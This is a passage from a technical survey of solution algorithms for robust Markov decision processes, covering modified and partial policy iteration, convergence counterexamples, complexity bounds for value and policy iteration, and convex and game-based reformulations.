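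As with value iteration, the measured times stay below the limit that Iyengar expected from a logarithmic factor. At 2,000 states, robust policy iteration took 5.8 times as long as the ordinary version, against a limit of 7.6. However, this comparison cannot confirm the logarithmic factor, because the theory gives it only up to an unknown constant. If the ratio kept growing at the measured rate, it would pass the limit at about 3,000 states.

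Badger and colleagues likewise observe that robust policy iteration can be slower than value iteration in practice, because every evaluation requires computing nature's best response. Iyengar had already noted that exact evaluation takes too much computation for most applications and that a fixed number of sweeps usually replaces it. *Robust Modified Policy Iteration* extends this compromise to a family of algorithms ranging from value iteration to policy iteration.

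## Variants that evaluate each policy only partly

Evaluating a poor policy precisely wastes computation, because the planner is about to replace that policy. For ordinary MDPs, *Modified Policy Iteration Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (Puterman and Shin, 1978) therefore proposed sweeping a few times with the policy held fixed and then improving it. The paper showed that all such algorithms converge at least as quickly as value iteration. This idea can save more computation in robust MDPs, where exact evaluation takes more computation. However, some equally natural shortcuts never converge.

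### A chosen number of evaluation sweeps

Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) carried the idea over to robust MDPs in *Robust Modified Policy Iteration*. Each round of their algorithm, RMPI, starts from an estimate $V_k$ and has two steps:

1. Make one full sweep to get $\mathcal{L}V_k$, and let $\pi$ be the policy that takes a maximising action in each state.
2. Apply the fixed-policy operator $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ another $j$ times, so that $V_{k+1}=\mathcal{L}_\pi^{\,j}\,\mathcal{L}V_k$.

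With $j=0$, the algorithm is robust value iteration. As $j$ grows, $V_{k+1}$ approaches the robust value $V^\pi$, and it becomes robust policy iteration. With 10 actions per state, ten evaluation sweeps take as much computation as one full sweep.

In the machine example with $j=10$ and an initial estimate of zero, the first round evaluates "run" and every later round evaluates "careful". The estimate is within 0.01 of the optimal value after 8 rounds. These rounds take 88 sweeps, slightly more than the 83 that value iteration takes, but only 8 of the 88 compare actions.

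### The starting condition

Kaufman and Schaefer's convergence proof needs estimates that approach the optimum from one side. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the proof as starting at or above the optimal value and moving down, which suits a decision maker who minimises costs. When the planner maximises rewards, the estimates rise from a start that satisfies $V_0\le\mathcal{L}V_0$. This condition holds for $V_0=0$ if no reward is negative, and for $V_0=-R/(1-\gamma)$ in every state if rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$.

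Suppose $V_k\le\mathcal{L}V_k$. Since $\pi$ is greedy, $\mathcal{L}V_k=\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k$, and repeated use of $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ preserves the order:

$$V_k\le\mathcal{L}V_k=\mathcal{L}_\pi V_k\le\mathcal{L}_\pi^2V_k\le\dots\le\mathcal{L}_\pi^{\,j+1}V_k=V_{k+1}\le V^\pi\le V^*.$$

One more evaluation sweep would not lower the estimate either, so $V_{k+1}\le\mathcal{L}_\pi V_{k+1}\le\mathcal{L}V_{k+1}$, and the next round starts under the same condition. Because $V_{k+1}$ lies between $\mathcal{L}V_k$ and $V^*$, its error is at most $\gamma$ times the error of $V_k$. Hence

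$$0\le V^*-V_k\le\gamma^k\,\|V^*-V_0\|.$$

The robust value of the policy chosen in round $k$ lies between $V_k$ and $V^*$, so the same bound applies to that policy. The bound limits the distance to the optimal value after $k$ rounds, but not the work needed to reach the optimum exactly. It does not depend on $j$, so the guarantee per round is no better than for value iteration, although each round takes more computation.

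Estimates that start above the optimal values can later fall below them. If the machine example starts at 100 in both states, "run" is the greedy action, and a long evaluation takes $V(G)$ down towards 63.0, below the optimal 66.9. The algorithm still converges, because the run can be compared with one whose start is lower by a constant $c$ in every state, with $c$ large enough that the lowered start satisfies the condition. Subtracting $c$ from every state's estimate lowers $\mathcal{L}V$ and $\mathcal{L}_\pi V$ by $\gamma c$ and leaves the greedy actions unchanged. Both runs therefore choose the same policies, provided they break ties alike, and after $k$ rounds their estimates differ by only $\gamma^{k(j+1)}c$, which tends to zero. In the machine example $c=100$ is enough, and the lowered start is zero in both states.

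The one-sided bounds therefore depend on the starting condition, but convergence does not. The argument also holds when $j$ changes from round to round. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann list a guaranteed rate of $\gamma$ as an advantage of their method over RMPI, but exact RMPI also has that rate when it starts from below.

### Stopping, and inexact inner problems

Kaufman and Schaefer base their stopping criteria on the span seminorm, the difference between a vector's largest and smallest entries. The one-sided bounds from the analysis of value iteration imply that the greedy policy loses at most the span of the changes in a full sweep, divided by $1-\gamma$.

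In the machine example with $j=10$, the full sweep in round 2 limits the loss to about 4.7, and the one in round 3 limits it to less than 0.001. A planner who wants only a good policy can stop there, five rounds before the values come within 0.01.

The inexact version of RMPI solves each inner problem only to a specified tolerance, as relative-entropy sets require. Suppose every computed action value is at most $\delta$ too low, and the computed changes in a full sweep lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$. Then $\mathcal{L}V\le V+c_2+\delta$ and $\mathcal{L}_\pi V\ge V+c_1$, which gives

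$$V^*-V^\pi\le\frac{c_2-c_1+\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound holds regardless of the errors the solver made in earlier sweeps. It can guarantee that the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal only if the tolerance $\delta$ is at most $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 therefore requires a tolerance of 0.01 or less.

Kaufman and Schaefer conclude from their numerical studies that RMPI can significantly reduce computation time. Results from later tests against other algorithms were more mixed.

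### Tolerances that tighten on a schedule

Partial policy iteration (PPI), the algorithm of Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, fixes the accuracy of each evaluation instead of the number of sweeps. The planner chooses a sequence of tolerances $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ that shrinks towards zero. Round $k$ picks a policy $\pi_k$ that is greedy for the previous estimate, and then looks for a new estimate $V_k$ with

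$$\|\mathcal{L}_{\pi_k}V_k-V_k\|\le(1-\gamma)\,\tau_k.$$

This puts $V_k$ within $\tau_k$ of the policy's true robust value. Any method for ordinary MDPs can find such an estimate. Satia and Lave's loop, in which nature carries out policy iteration, helps when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and plain sweeps converge slowly. RMPI corresponds to the special case that evaluates the policy by value iteration.

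Nature's policy iteration approaches the policy's value from above, so $V_k$ may exceed even $V^*$, and the upward proof for RMPI no longer applies. The proof for PPI follows the policies' true values instead. An error of $\tau_k$ in the estimate changes each action value by at most $\gamma\tau_k$, so the next policy falls short of a truly greedy one by at most $2\gamma\tau_k$ in a single step. Over an unlimited horizon such shortfalls add up to at most $2\gamma\tau_k/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore

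$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_{k+1}}\|\le\gamma\,\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|+\frac{2\gamma\,\tau_k}{1-\gamma}.$$

A new policy can be worse than the old one, but by no more than the last term. If the tolerance stayed at a constant $\tau$, the bound would level off at $2\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. The convergence theorem therefore requires the tolerances to shrink faster than $\gamma^k$. If $\tau_{k+1}\le\beta\gamma\,\tau_k$ for some $\beta<1$, then

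$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_{k+1}}\|\le\gamma^k\left(\|V^*-V^{\pi_1}\|+\frac{2\tau_1}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

Convergence is linear because each further round multiplies the bound by $\gamma$. The bound limits how far the policy's robust value can be from the optimum after a given number of rounds. It does not include the work within a round, which grows as the tolerance tightens, or give the round in which an optimal policy appears.

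PPI stops when $\|\mathcal{L}V_k-V_k\|+\|\mathcal{L}_{\pi_k}V_k-V_k\|<(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. The first term bounds the distance from $V_k$ to $V^*$ and the second the distance from $V_k$ to $V^{\pi_k}$, so the policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. The 2020 preprint of *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* tested only the first term, assuming that $\pi_k$ is greedy for $V_k$, but the algorithm chose $\pi_k$ using the previous estimate. If a loose evaluation happened to produce $V^*$, the old test would have accepted $\pi_k$ even if it was a poor policy.

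### Speed tests

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* compares the three algorithms on two problems with $\gamma=0.995$. The first is an inventory problem, in which a retailer decides how much stock to order under random demand. This problem has many actions, each with many possible next states. The second is a discretised cart-pole problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. This problem has only two actions, each with few possible next states. The uncertainty sets were L1 balls with plain or weighted norms, and all three algorithms used the same fast method for the inner problems. RMPI made 1,000 evaluation sweeps per round. The table gives running times in seconds for some of the (s,a)-rectangular problems.

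| Problem | Norm | States | Value iteration | RMPI | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | weighted | 100 | 10.28 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Inventory | plain | 1,000 | 8.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Inventory | weighted | 1,000 | 393.90 | 14.36 | 6.90 |
| Cart-pole | plain | 20,000 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Cart-pole | weighted | 20,000 | 6.37 | 3.22 | 0.62 |

Across the twelve (s,a)-rectangular tests, PPI was 1 to 73 times as fast as value iteration. The speedup was largest on the inventory problems, where a full sweep has to compare many actions. With s-rectangular sets, for which RMPI is not available, PPI was 3 to 23 times as fast as value iteration.

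RMPI beat PPI on the two larger inventory problems with plain norms and lost to it elsewhere. The comparison is weak evidence of how good RMPI can be, because nobody tuned the number of sweeps. At this discount factor, 1,000 sweeps shrink the evaluation error at least 150-fold, so RMPI was close to full policy iteration in every round. Fewer sweeps might have worked better, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann acknowledge that the effect of the number of sweeps is not well understood.

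PPI used a more flexible rule, setting each new tolerance to the smaller of $\gamma^2\tau_k$ and half the accuracy that the last evaluation had certified. The second option at least halves the tolerance every round. At $\gamma=0.995$, this reduces the term added to the initial error in the theorem from $80{,}000\,\tau_1$, its value with the factor $\gamma^2$ alone, to about $800\,\tau_1$.

### Updating the policy and nature's response together

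RMPI and PPI both allow nature's response to change while they evaluate a policy. The joint update of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak instead fixes both the greedy policy and nature's worst response to it, then computes the value of that pair.

A problem with a single decision state A and $\gamma=0.9$ shows how this can fail. Under the first action, nature can keep the process in A with a reward of 1, end it with a reward of 0, or choose any mixture of the two. The second action keeps the process in A and earns $-1$. The optimal robust value is 0, because the planner takes the first action and nature ends the process immediately. Suppose the joint update starts from an estimate of 10, the largest possible discounted return.

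| Estimate for A | First action | Second action | Frozen pair | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (nature ends the process) | 8 | second action | $-10$ |
| $-10$ | $-8$ (nature keeps it in A) | $-10$ | first action, stay in A | 10 |

The third round repeats the first, and the estimates alternate between 10 and $-10$ forever. In the second round the planner finds the optimal action, but the update values it at 10 because nature must keep the process in A. That response was nature's best only while the value of A was estimated at $-10$. Robust policy iteration would find the correct value of 0 and stop, because it would let nature respond again.

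The joint update is Newton's method for $V=\mathcal{L}V$, just as Satia and Lave's loop is for a fixed policy. With the policy fixed, $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is concave, so its tangents lie above it and the estimates decrease monotonically. Maximising over actions destroys this concavity. In the example, the graph of $\mathcal{L}$ rises, stays flat between about $-1.1$ and 1.1, and rises again. Using the tangents to the two sloping parts, the update moves the estimate back and forth across the flat part, where the solution lies.

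Filar and Tolwinski proposed a remedy in 1991. Their method shortens the Newton step until it sufficiently reduces the sum of the squared differences between $\mathcal{L}V$ and $V$. They claimed a proof of convergence, but Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states, $\gamma=0.6$ and no choices for the planner. State 1 has reward $-\sqrt2/2$, and nature decides whether it leads to state 2 or state 3. States 2 and 3 each return to themselves, with rewards of $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$ per step, respectively.

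If the estimate starts at zero, states 2 and 3 have equal estimated values, so nature may pick state 3. The linear system then gives values of about 0.04, $-1.25$ and 1.25. Moving the estimate any fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards these values makes state 2 worse than state 3, so nature switches to state 2. The sum of squares then increases by about $0.121\alpha+1.129\alpha^2$ for every step length, so the method keeps shortening the step and never leaves its starting point.

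The 1991 proof has a gap because the sum of squares has kinks where nature's choice changes, and a step of the required kind may not exist at a kink. Filar and Tolwinski's theorem assumes a different starting point, but the method also fails from there in a second example by Badger and colleagues. Without the safeguard, the full Newton step would have solved the first example in two rounds, because policy iteration by one player alone converges.

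Their own algorithm, residual conditioned policy iteration (RCPI), uses a simpler check. It computes the joint update and measures the residual, the largest difference between $\mathcal{L}V$ and $V$ in any state. If the residual has fallen by at least the factor $\gamma$, the algorithm keeps the new estimate. Otherwise it either repairs the new estimate with a limited number of full sweeps or discards it and makes one full sweep from the old estimate. In the single-state example, the residual is 2 at both 10 and $-10$, so the check detects the cycle immediately.

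With exact inner solutions, the residual after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial one, and

$$\|V_k-V^*\|\le\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\|\mathcal{L}V_0-V_0\|.$$

This again bounds the distance to the optimal value after $k$ rounds. The bound guarantees a given accuracy after the same number of rounds as for value iteration, and only experiments can show that the joint updates help.

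Badger and colleagues tested the algorithms on s-rectangular problems with L1 sets. Their small instances used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. The table shows median times in seconds, with no limit on RCPI's repair sweeps.

| Small problems | Value iteration | Robust policy iteration | PPI | RCPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gambler's ruin | 8.7 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
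| Gridworld | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

In gambler's ruin, a player bets until reaching a target sum or going broke, and the only reward comes at the target. Each full sweep propagates that reward back by one state, so careful evaluation of the states it has not yet reached is useless. This explains why value iteration beat both policy iteration and PPI on this problem.

On larger instances, with discount factors up to 0.999, RCPI took a median of 85 seconds for the inventory problems, compared with more than six and a half hours for value iteration. For gambler's ruin, it was only twice as fast as value iteration. Across these robust problems, RCPI's largest median speedup over value iteration was a factor of about 280, and it was two to four times as fast as PPI, although Badger and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent algorithms.

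The unguarded joint update had almost the same median times as RCPI, including 87 seconds on the large inventory problems. On some of these problems, however, the update stopped making progress and cycled between suboptimal estimates, and the median does not reflect these failures.

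## What an approximate value leaves undecided

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and Iyengar (2005) proved that robust value iteration comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal robust value and, with small enough tolerances, also returns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) proved that robust modified policy iteration converges. Among these algorithms, only Iyengar's policy iteration can stop at an exactly optimal policy, but its termination proof bounds the number of rounds only by the number of policies. Asadi and colleagues point out that none of these works gives a polynomial bound for computing the exact value, and that a later claim of such a bound for L∞ uncertainty sets was an oversight.

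### Nearly tied actions

A value estimate can be very accurate while the action chosen from it is wrong. An ordinary MDP can show this, because it is a robust MDP whose uncertainty sets each contain a single distribution. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the planner chooses once, between two actions in the starting state. The first action gives a reward of $r$ immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing immediately and 1 at every later step, so its value is $0.9+0.9^2+\dots=9$. Set $r=9-9\cdot10^{-k}$, which is 8.1 for $k=1$, 8.91 for $k=2$ and 8.991 for $k=3$. The second action is then better by $9\cdot10^{-k}$.

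Value iteration from zero underestimates the steady payments. After $j$ sweeps, its estimate for the state that pays 1 per step is $10\,(1-0.9^j)$. The next sweep therefore values the second action at $9\,(1-0.9^j)$ and the first at $9\,(1-10^{-k})$. The second comes out ahead only when $0.9^j\le10^{-k}$, that is, when

$$j\ge\frac{k\ln10}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx21.85\,k.$$

Value iteration thus selects the wrong action for about $22k$ sweeps: 22 sweeps at $k=1$, 219 at $k=10$ and 1,093 at $k=50$. The model has three states and four state-action pairs for every $k$, and only the number of digits in $r$ grows with $k$. At $k=4$, all values are within 0.01 of their true values after 66 sweeps, but the selected action stays wrong for another 22 sweeps.

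Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove the general result with a similar model. Their best one-off reward is worth less than the steady stream of rewards by a fraction $e^{-M}$, and value iteration needs more than $M/\ln(1/\gamma)$ sweeps to find the optimal action. Since $M$ can grow as fast as one likes with the number of actions, so can the number of sweeps. They mention exponential growth as an example, but this is relative to the number of actions, not the length of the input. A shortfall of about $e^{-M}$ takes a number of digits proportional to $M$ to write down, so the number of sweeps is only proportional to the number of digits.

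On the same example, policy iteration computes the exact value of the steady payments, 10, and switches to the second action in the first round, whatever $k$ is. Modified policy iteration with a fixed number of evaluation sweeps needs fewer rounds than value iteration, but still about $22k$ sweeps in total. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) cites a proof that modified policy iteration is not strongly polynomial for finding optimal policies either.

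Rough estimates can prove that an action is optimal if the actions are not nearly tied. If the next sweep would raise the estimate by at least $c_1$ and at most $c_2$ in every state, the one-sided bounds imply that an action cannot be optimal when its computed value is more than $\gamma(c_2-c_1)/(1-\gamma)$ below the best one. Pérez uses this test in policy iteration to discard actions. In the seventh sweep of value iteration on the machine example, the test rules out running at full speed. This proves that careful running is exactly optimal while both value estimates are still about 30 too low.

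The test cannot detect an exact tie. If $r=9$, both actions are optimal, but after $j$ sweeps the second still looks worse by $9\cdot0.9^j$. The test allows a shortfall of exactly this size, so it keeps both actions after every sweep without ever proving them equal. Recognising a tie requires knowing how small a nonzero difference between the values of two actions can be.

### From a small error to an exact policy

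Rational data put a lower limit on such differences. Define the gap of an action as the amount by which it falls short at the optimal value:

$$g(s,a)=V^*(s)-\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

Optimal actions have a gap of zero. A policy that takes an action with a positive gap loses at least that gap, because $V^\pi\le V^*$ implies

$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]\le V^*(s)-g(s,\pi(s)).$$

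Conversely, if all the actions of a policy have zero gaps, then $V^*$ solves the policy's own equation, so the policy is optimal. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is therefore exactly optimal if $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest positive gap. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) uses the same relation between gaps and losses.

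When the uncertainty sets are polytopes with rational coefficients, this smallest gap cannot be too small:

1. Nature can always choose a corner of each polytope. A corner solves a system of linear equations taken from the constraints. By Cramer's rule, its coordinates are ratios of determinants, and their number of digits is polynomial in the input length.
2. Fix an optimal policy and nature's worst corners. $V^*$ then solves a linear system with these coordinates as coefficients, so it too is rational, with polynomially many digits.
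3. Each gap is the difference between two rational numbers of this kind. Its denominator is at most $2^B$, where $B$ is polynomial in the input length, so a positive gap is at least $2^{-B}$.

Zhong and Ye prove a similar bound for the differences between actions at the value of any deterministic policy, not only at $V^*$.

The planner can now run value iteration until the greedy policy must be optimal. If the estimate is within $\eta$ of $V^*$, the greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so $\eta=(1-\gamma)2^{-B}/2$ is small enough. Substituting this into the earlier bound on the number of sweeps gives

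$$k\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(B\ln2+\ln\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling sketch this argument for ordinary MDPs in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013, first published in 1995) and credit the analysis to Tseng.

For a fixed discount factor, the number of sweeps is polynomial in the input length. Each sweep solves one linear program per state-action pair and adds at most polynomially many digits to the numbers, so the computation takes polynomial time. To get the exact value, the planner applies the same reasoning to the corners of nature's polytopes and then solves one linear system. This argument uses little beyond the 2005 convergence theorem and standard facts about linear equations. Yet Pérez described the exact problem for polytopes given by inequalities as open until 2026, and settled it for a fixed discount factor using policy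 iteration.

The bound is not strongly polynomial, because it depends on $B$, which counts digits. The near-tie example shows that a sharper analysis of value iteration could not remove this dependence. In that example, $r$ is a multiple of $10^{-k}$ and the other action is worth exactly 9, so if the two values are unequal, they differ by at least $10^{-k}$. After $22k+28$ sweeps, the error is small enough to guarantee that the greedy action is optimal, even if $r=9$. When $r=9-9\cdot10^{-k}$, value iteration needs about $22k$ of them. The rounding argument fails for curved uncertainty sets, because $V^*$ can be irrational and then has no denominator to bound.

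### A discount factor close to 1

If $\gamma$ is part of the input, $B$ is still polynomial in the input length, but the bound multiplies $B$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which can be exponential in that length. Littman and colleagues give a family of problems in which value iteration takes that long. In terms of rewards, it is the previous example with $r=\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. The steady payments are worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the second action is better by $\gamma$. Value iteration from zero selects the first action until $\gamma^j\le1-\gamma$, which takes about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ sweeps.

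| $\gamma$ | One-off reward $r$ | Advantage of the second action | Sweeps with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 998.001 | 0.999 | 6,905 |
| 0.999999 | 999,998.000001 | 0.999999 | about 13.8 million |

The actions here differ by almost 1, so the delay comes from the discount factor and not from a tiny gap.

A shortcut that computed the result of a late sweep without performing all the earlier ones would avoid this computation. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that no efficient shortcut exists in general. They prove that, for an ordinary MDP and a sweep number $n$ written in binary, deciding whether a given action is a maximising one in sweep $n$ is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest solvable in exponential time and has no polynomial-time algorithm.

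Ordinary infinite-horizon MDPs can still be solved efficiently despite this result. Linear programming finds the optimal value without any sweeps, in time that depends on the number of digits in $\gamma$ rather than on $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### The direct linear program is not convex

Iyengar's direct robust version of the linear program for ordinary MDPs minimises $\sum_sV(s)$ while requiring $V(s)$ to be at least the worst-case value of every action. As the section on policy iteration explained, each such constraint permits a union of half-spaces, which need not be convex. In the machine example, two estimates that satisfy all the constraints have a midpoint that violates one:

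| Estimate $(V(G),V(B))$ | Nature's probability of staying in G | Worst-case value of "run" | Constraint $V(G)\ge$ "run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (73, 63) | 0.7 | 73 | holds |
| (109, 119) | 0.9 | 109 | holds |
| (91, 91) | any | 91.9 | fails |

In the second row the broken state has the higher estimate, so nature favors keeping the machine working. In each of the first two rows, one distribution satisfies the constraint. At the midpoint the two states have equal estimates, so every distribution gives the same value, 91.9, and none satisfies the constraint.

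The program still has the correct solution, because $V^*$ is the smallest estimate that meets all the constraints. But the planner cannot use linear programming algorithms to find it, because they require a convex region and this one is not convex. Treating nature's probabilities as additional variables does not help, since the constraints then contain products of two unknowns, $p(s')\,V(s')$. Reversing the inequalities and maximising does not help either, because each state then needs only one action that satisfies its constraints. The permitted estimates therefore form a union of polyhedra, one for every deterministic policy. Zhong and Ye describe both obstacles.

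*On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2022) traces the difficulty to the shape of the robust Bellman operator. In an example with two states and three actions, the paper plots the operator's value in one state as the estimate moves along a straight line. The slope falls where nature changes its distribution and rises where the planner changes action, so the operator is neither concave nor convex. If nature also maximised the reward, both kinds of switch would raise the slope, and the program would be convex.

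Their solution is to smooth the maximum over actions and then change variables. They replace the maximum by a logarithm of averaged exponentials with a sharpness parameter $b$. Let $x(s)=e^{bV(s)}$, let $\nu(a)$ be the fixed weight of action $a$ in the average, and let the reward depend only on the state and action. The condition that $V$ is at most its smoothed update becomes

$$x(s)\le\sum_a\nu(a)\,e^{b\,r(s,a)}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\prod_{s'}x(s')^{\gamma p(s')}.$$

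The exponents in each product add up to $\gamma<1$, which makes the product concave in $x$. Minima and positive sums of concave functions are also concave, so this constraint defines a convex region.

However, smoothing makes the answer approximate again. With $m$ actions, the computed value can be too low by up to $\ln m/(b(1-\gamma))$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 10 actions and $\gamma=0.9$ requires $b\approx2{,}303$, and a reward of 10 then produces the coefficient $10^{10{,}000}$. The formulation shows that a convex program can approximate the robust value to any accuracy, but not that solving the program is practical. In 2026 Zhong and Ye constructed an exact linear program that encodes a run of policy iteration instead of using these constraints directly. Its size is polynomial when the discount factor is fixed.

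### Additive and multiplicative error

An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy loses at most $\varepsilon$, and tiny gaps do no harm to an additive guarantee of this kind. Feinberg and He prove for ordinary MDPs that value iteration finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within a number of sweeps that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and the spread of the rewards and starting values. In the near-tie example, their bound is 87 sweeps for $\varepsilon=0.01$, whatever $k$ is. When $k$ is 3 or more, even the wrong action is 0.01-optimal. Their bound carries over to robust value iteration because the robust operator also shrinks the spread of the changes by at least the factor $\gamma$ in each sweep.

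An additive guarantee means little when the optimal value is close to zero. In a corridor of 100 states with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose the planner can quit with no reward or step forward in each state, and the only reward is 1 for stepping out of the last state. From the first state, always stepping forward is worth $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. If Iyengar's stopping test is set to guarantee values within 0.01, value iteration starting from zero stops after 66 sweeps, when the reward has affected the values of only the last 66 states. Both actions in the first state still appear to be worth zero, so a greedy policy may quit there and lose only 0.00003, which is the entire optimal value.

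A multiplicative guarantee would rule this out by requiring the policy to earn, say, 99% of the optimal value in every state. Asadi and colleagues note that value iteration easily gives additive guarantees but not multiplicative ones. At a fixed discount, the rounding argument gives a multiplicative guarantee. If rewards are nonnegative, every positive optimal value is at least $2^{-B}$ for a suitable polynomial $B$, so an additive error of $0.01\cdot2^{-B}$ is small enough. However, the number of sweeps then depends again on the number of digits in the data.

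Relative error has a weakness too, because it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10 and leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided the process continues after quitting or leaving the corridor. The policy that quits would then earn more than 99.999% of the optimum. A multiplicative guarantee is therefore useful mainly when zero has a definite meaning, such as when the value is the probability of reaching a goal.

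### When exactness matters

There is a strong case for approximation when a planner estimates the transition probabilities from data. In the machine example, lowering the worst-case reliability of careful running from 0.90 to 0.89 reduces the robust value from 66.9 to 65.8, about a hundred times the 0.01 tolerance used for value iteration. Few planners know such a limit to within 0.01, and exact computation cannot correct an error in the uncertainty set. Choosing the wrong action in a near-tie also loses little value, because an action that takes many sweeps to distinguish from the best one at a moderate discount factor is almost as good. Littman and colleagues, who wrote about ordinary MDPs, called the complexity results of their time "of marginal use to practitioners".

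Asadi and colleagues defend exact algorithms on two grounds. They regard computing the exact value as a basic theoretical question, which Ye had already answered for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and they note that an exact solution gives a stronger guarantee than an additive approximation. The objection about estimated data still stands, because a policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong uncertainty set may be suboptimal for the right one.

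The objection is weaker when the numbers are exact by definition. Turn-based games, in which two players control different states, are a special case of robust MDPs, and their rules fix the probabilities. Pérez gives another example by constructing a robust MDP whose optimal value equals the bisimulation distance, a measure of how differently two states of an MDP behave. A distance of zero means the two states are equivalent, but one cannot tell whether they are from an estimate of 0.001 with an error of up to 0.01.

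Pérez therefore studies the yes-or-no question of whether some policy guarantees at least a given threshold. In the near-tie example the optimal value is 9, so the answer for a threshold of 9 is yes, but value iteration from zero approaches 9 from below and never reaches it. For a threshold slightly above 9 the answer is no, yet the first sweeps look exactly the same. Only an exact method or a bound such as $2^{-B}$ can distinguish the two cases.

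Accepting an approximate answer also does not remove the dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.999999$, a planner who wants a policy within 0.5 of the optimum still needs the 13.8 million sweeps in the table, because the wrong action loses almost 1. Policy iteration solves that example in one improvement step.

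## How many policy improvements are needed at a fixed discount

The termination proof for policy iteration shows only that no policy recurs, so with $n$ states and $m$ actions it allows up to $m^n$ rounds. For ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, Ye (2011) proved a bound polynomial in $n$ and $m$ in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*. A proof for robust MDPs with arbitrary closed uncertainty sets came only in 2026, although several papers had already treated the question as settled.

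### Ordinary MDPs and two-player games

Policy iteration was already known to run in polynomial time on ordinary MDPs at a fixed discount. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, credit Meister and Holzbaur with a decades-old bound on the number of rounds. That bound grows with the number of digits in the data, so it isn't strongly polynomial. Ye (2005) published the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these problems, an interior-point method from linear programming, in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem*. Six years later, Ye showed that policy iteration, which Howard introduced in 1960 and practitioners prefer, is also strongly polynomial and has a better bound than the interior-point method.

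For $N$ states and $M$ actions in all states together, Ye's bound on the number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{MN}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the rewards or how close the actions are. Ye proved that in every sufficiently long run of rounds, the policy permanently drops at least one suboptimal action. There are only $M$ actions, so the algorithm must stop. The proof measures suboptimality using the linear program for ordinary MDPs and its dual. Robust MDPs have no direct counterpart of that program, so the proof doesn't apply to them without changes.

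Hansen and colleagues removed the linear program from the argument. They studied turn-based stochastic games, in which the player who controls the current state picks an action. The action determines a payment from one player to the other and a probability distribution over the next state. Strategy iteration, the standard algorithm for these games, is Iyengar's robust policy iteration with the first player as the planner and the opponent as nature.

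No compact linear program is known for these games either, so Hansen and colleagues measured directly how far each action falls short at the optimal values. They proved that strategy iteration stops within

$$(M+1)\left(1+\log_{1/\gamma}\frac{N^2}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

rounds, where $M$ counts the actions of both players. This gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based games at a fixed discount, and since an MDP is a game in which one player has no choices, it also improved Ye's bound by a factor of $N$. The journal version appeared in 2013.

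### Turning a robust MDP into a game

An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty sets are polytopes can be rewritten as a turn-based game, because nature loses nothing by choosing only corners. The construction has three steps:

1. Give every state of the MDP to the planner.
2. For every state-action pair $(s,a)$, add a state that belongs to nature. Taking action $a$ in $s$ leads there with certainty.
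3. In that new state, give nature one action for each corner $p$ of $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. This action pays the expected reward under $p$ and draws the next state from $p$.

The machine example becomes a game with five states and nine actions. The planner owns G and B and has three actions in total. Nature owns the other three states, one for each interval, and picks an endpoint in each.

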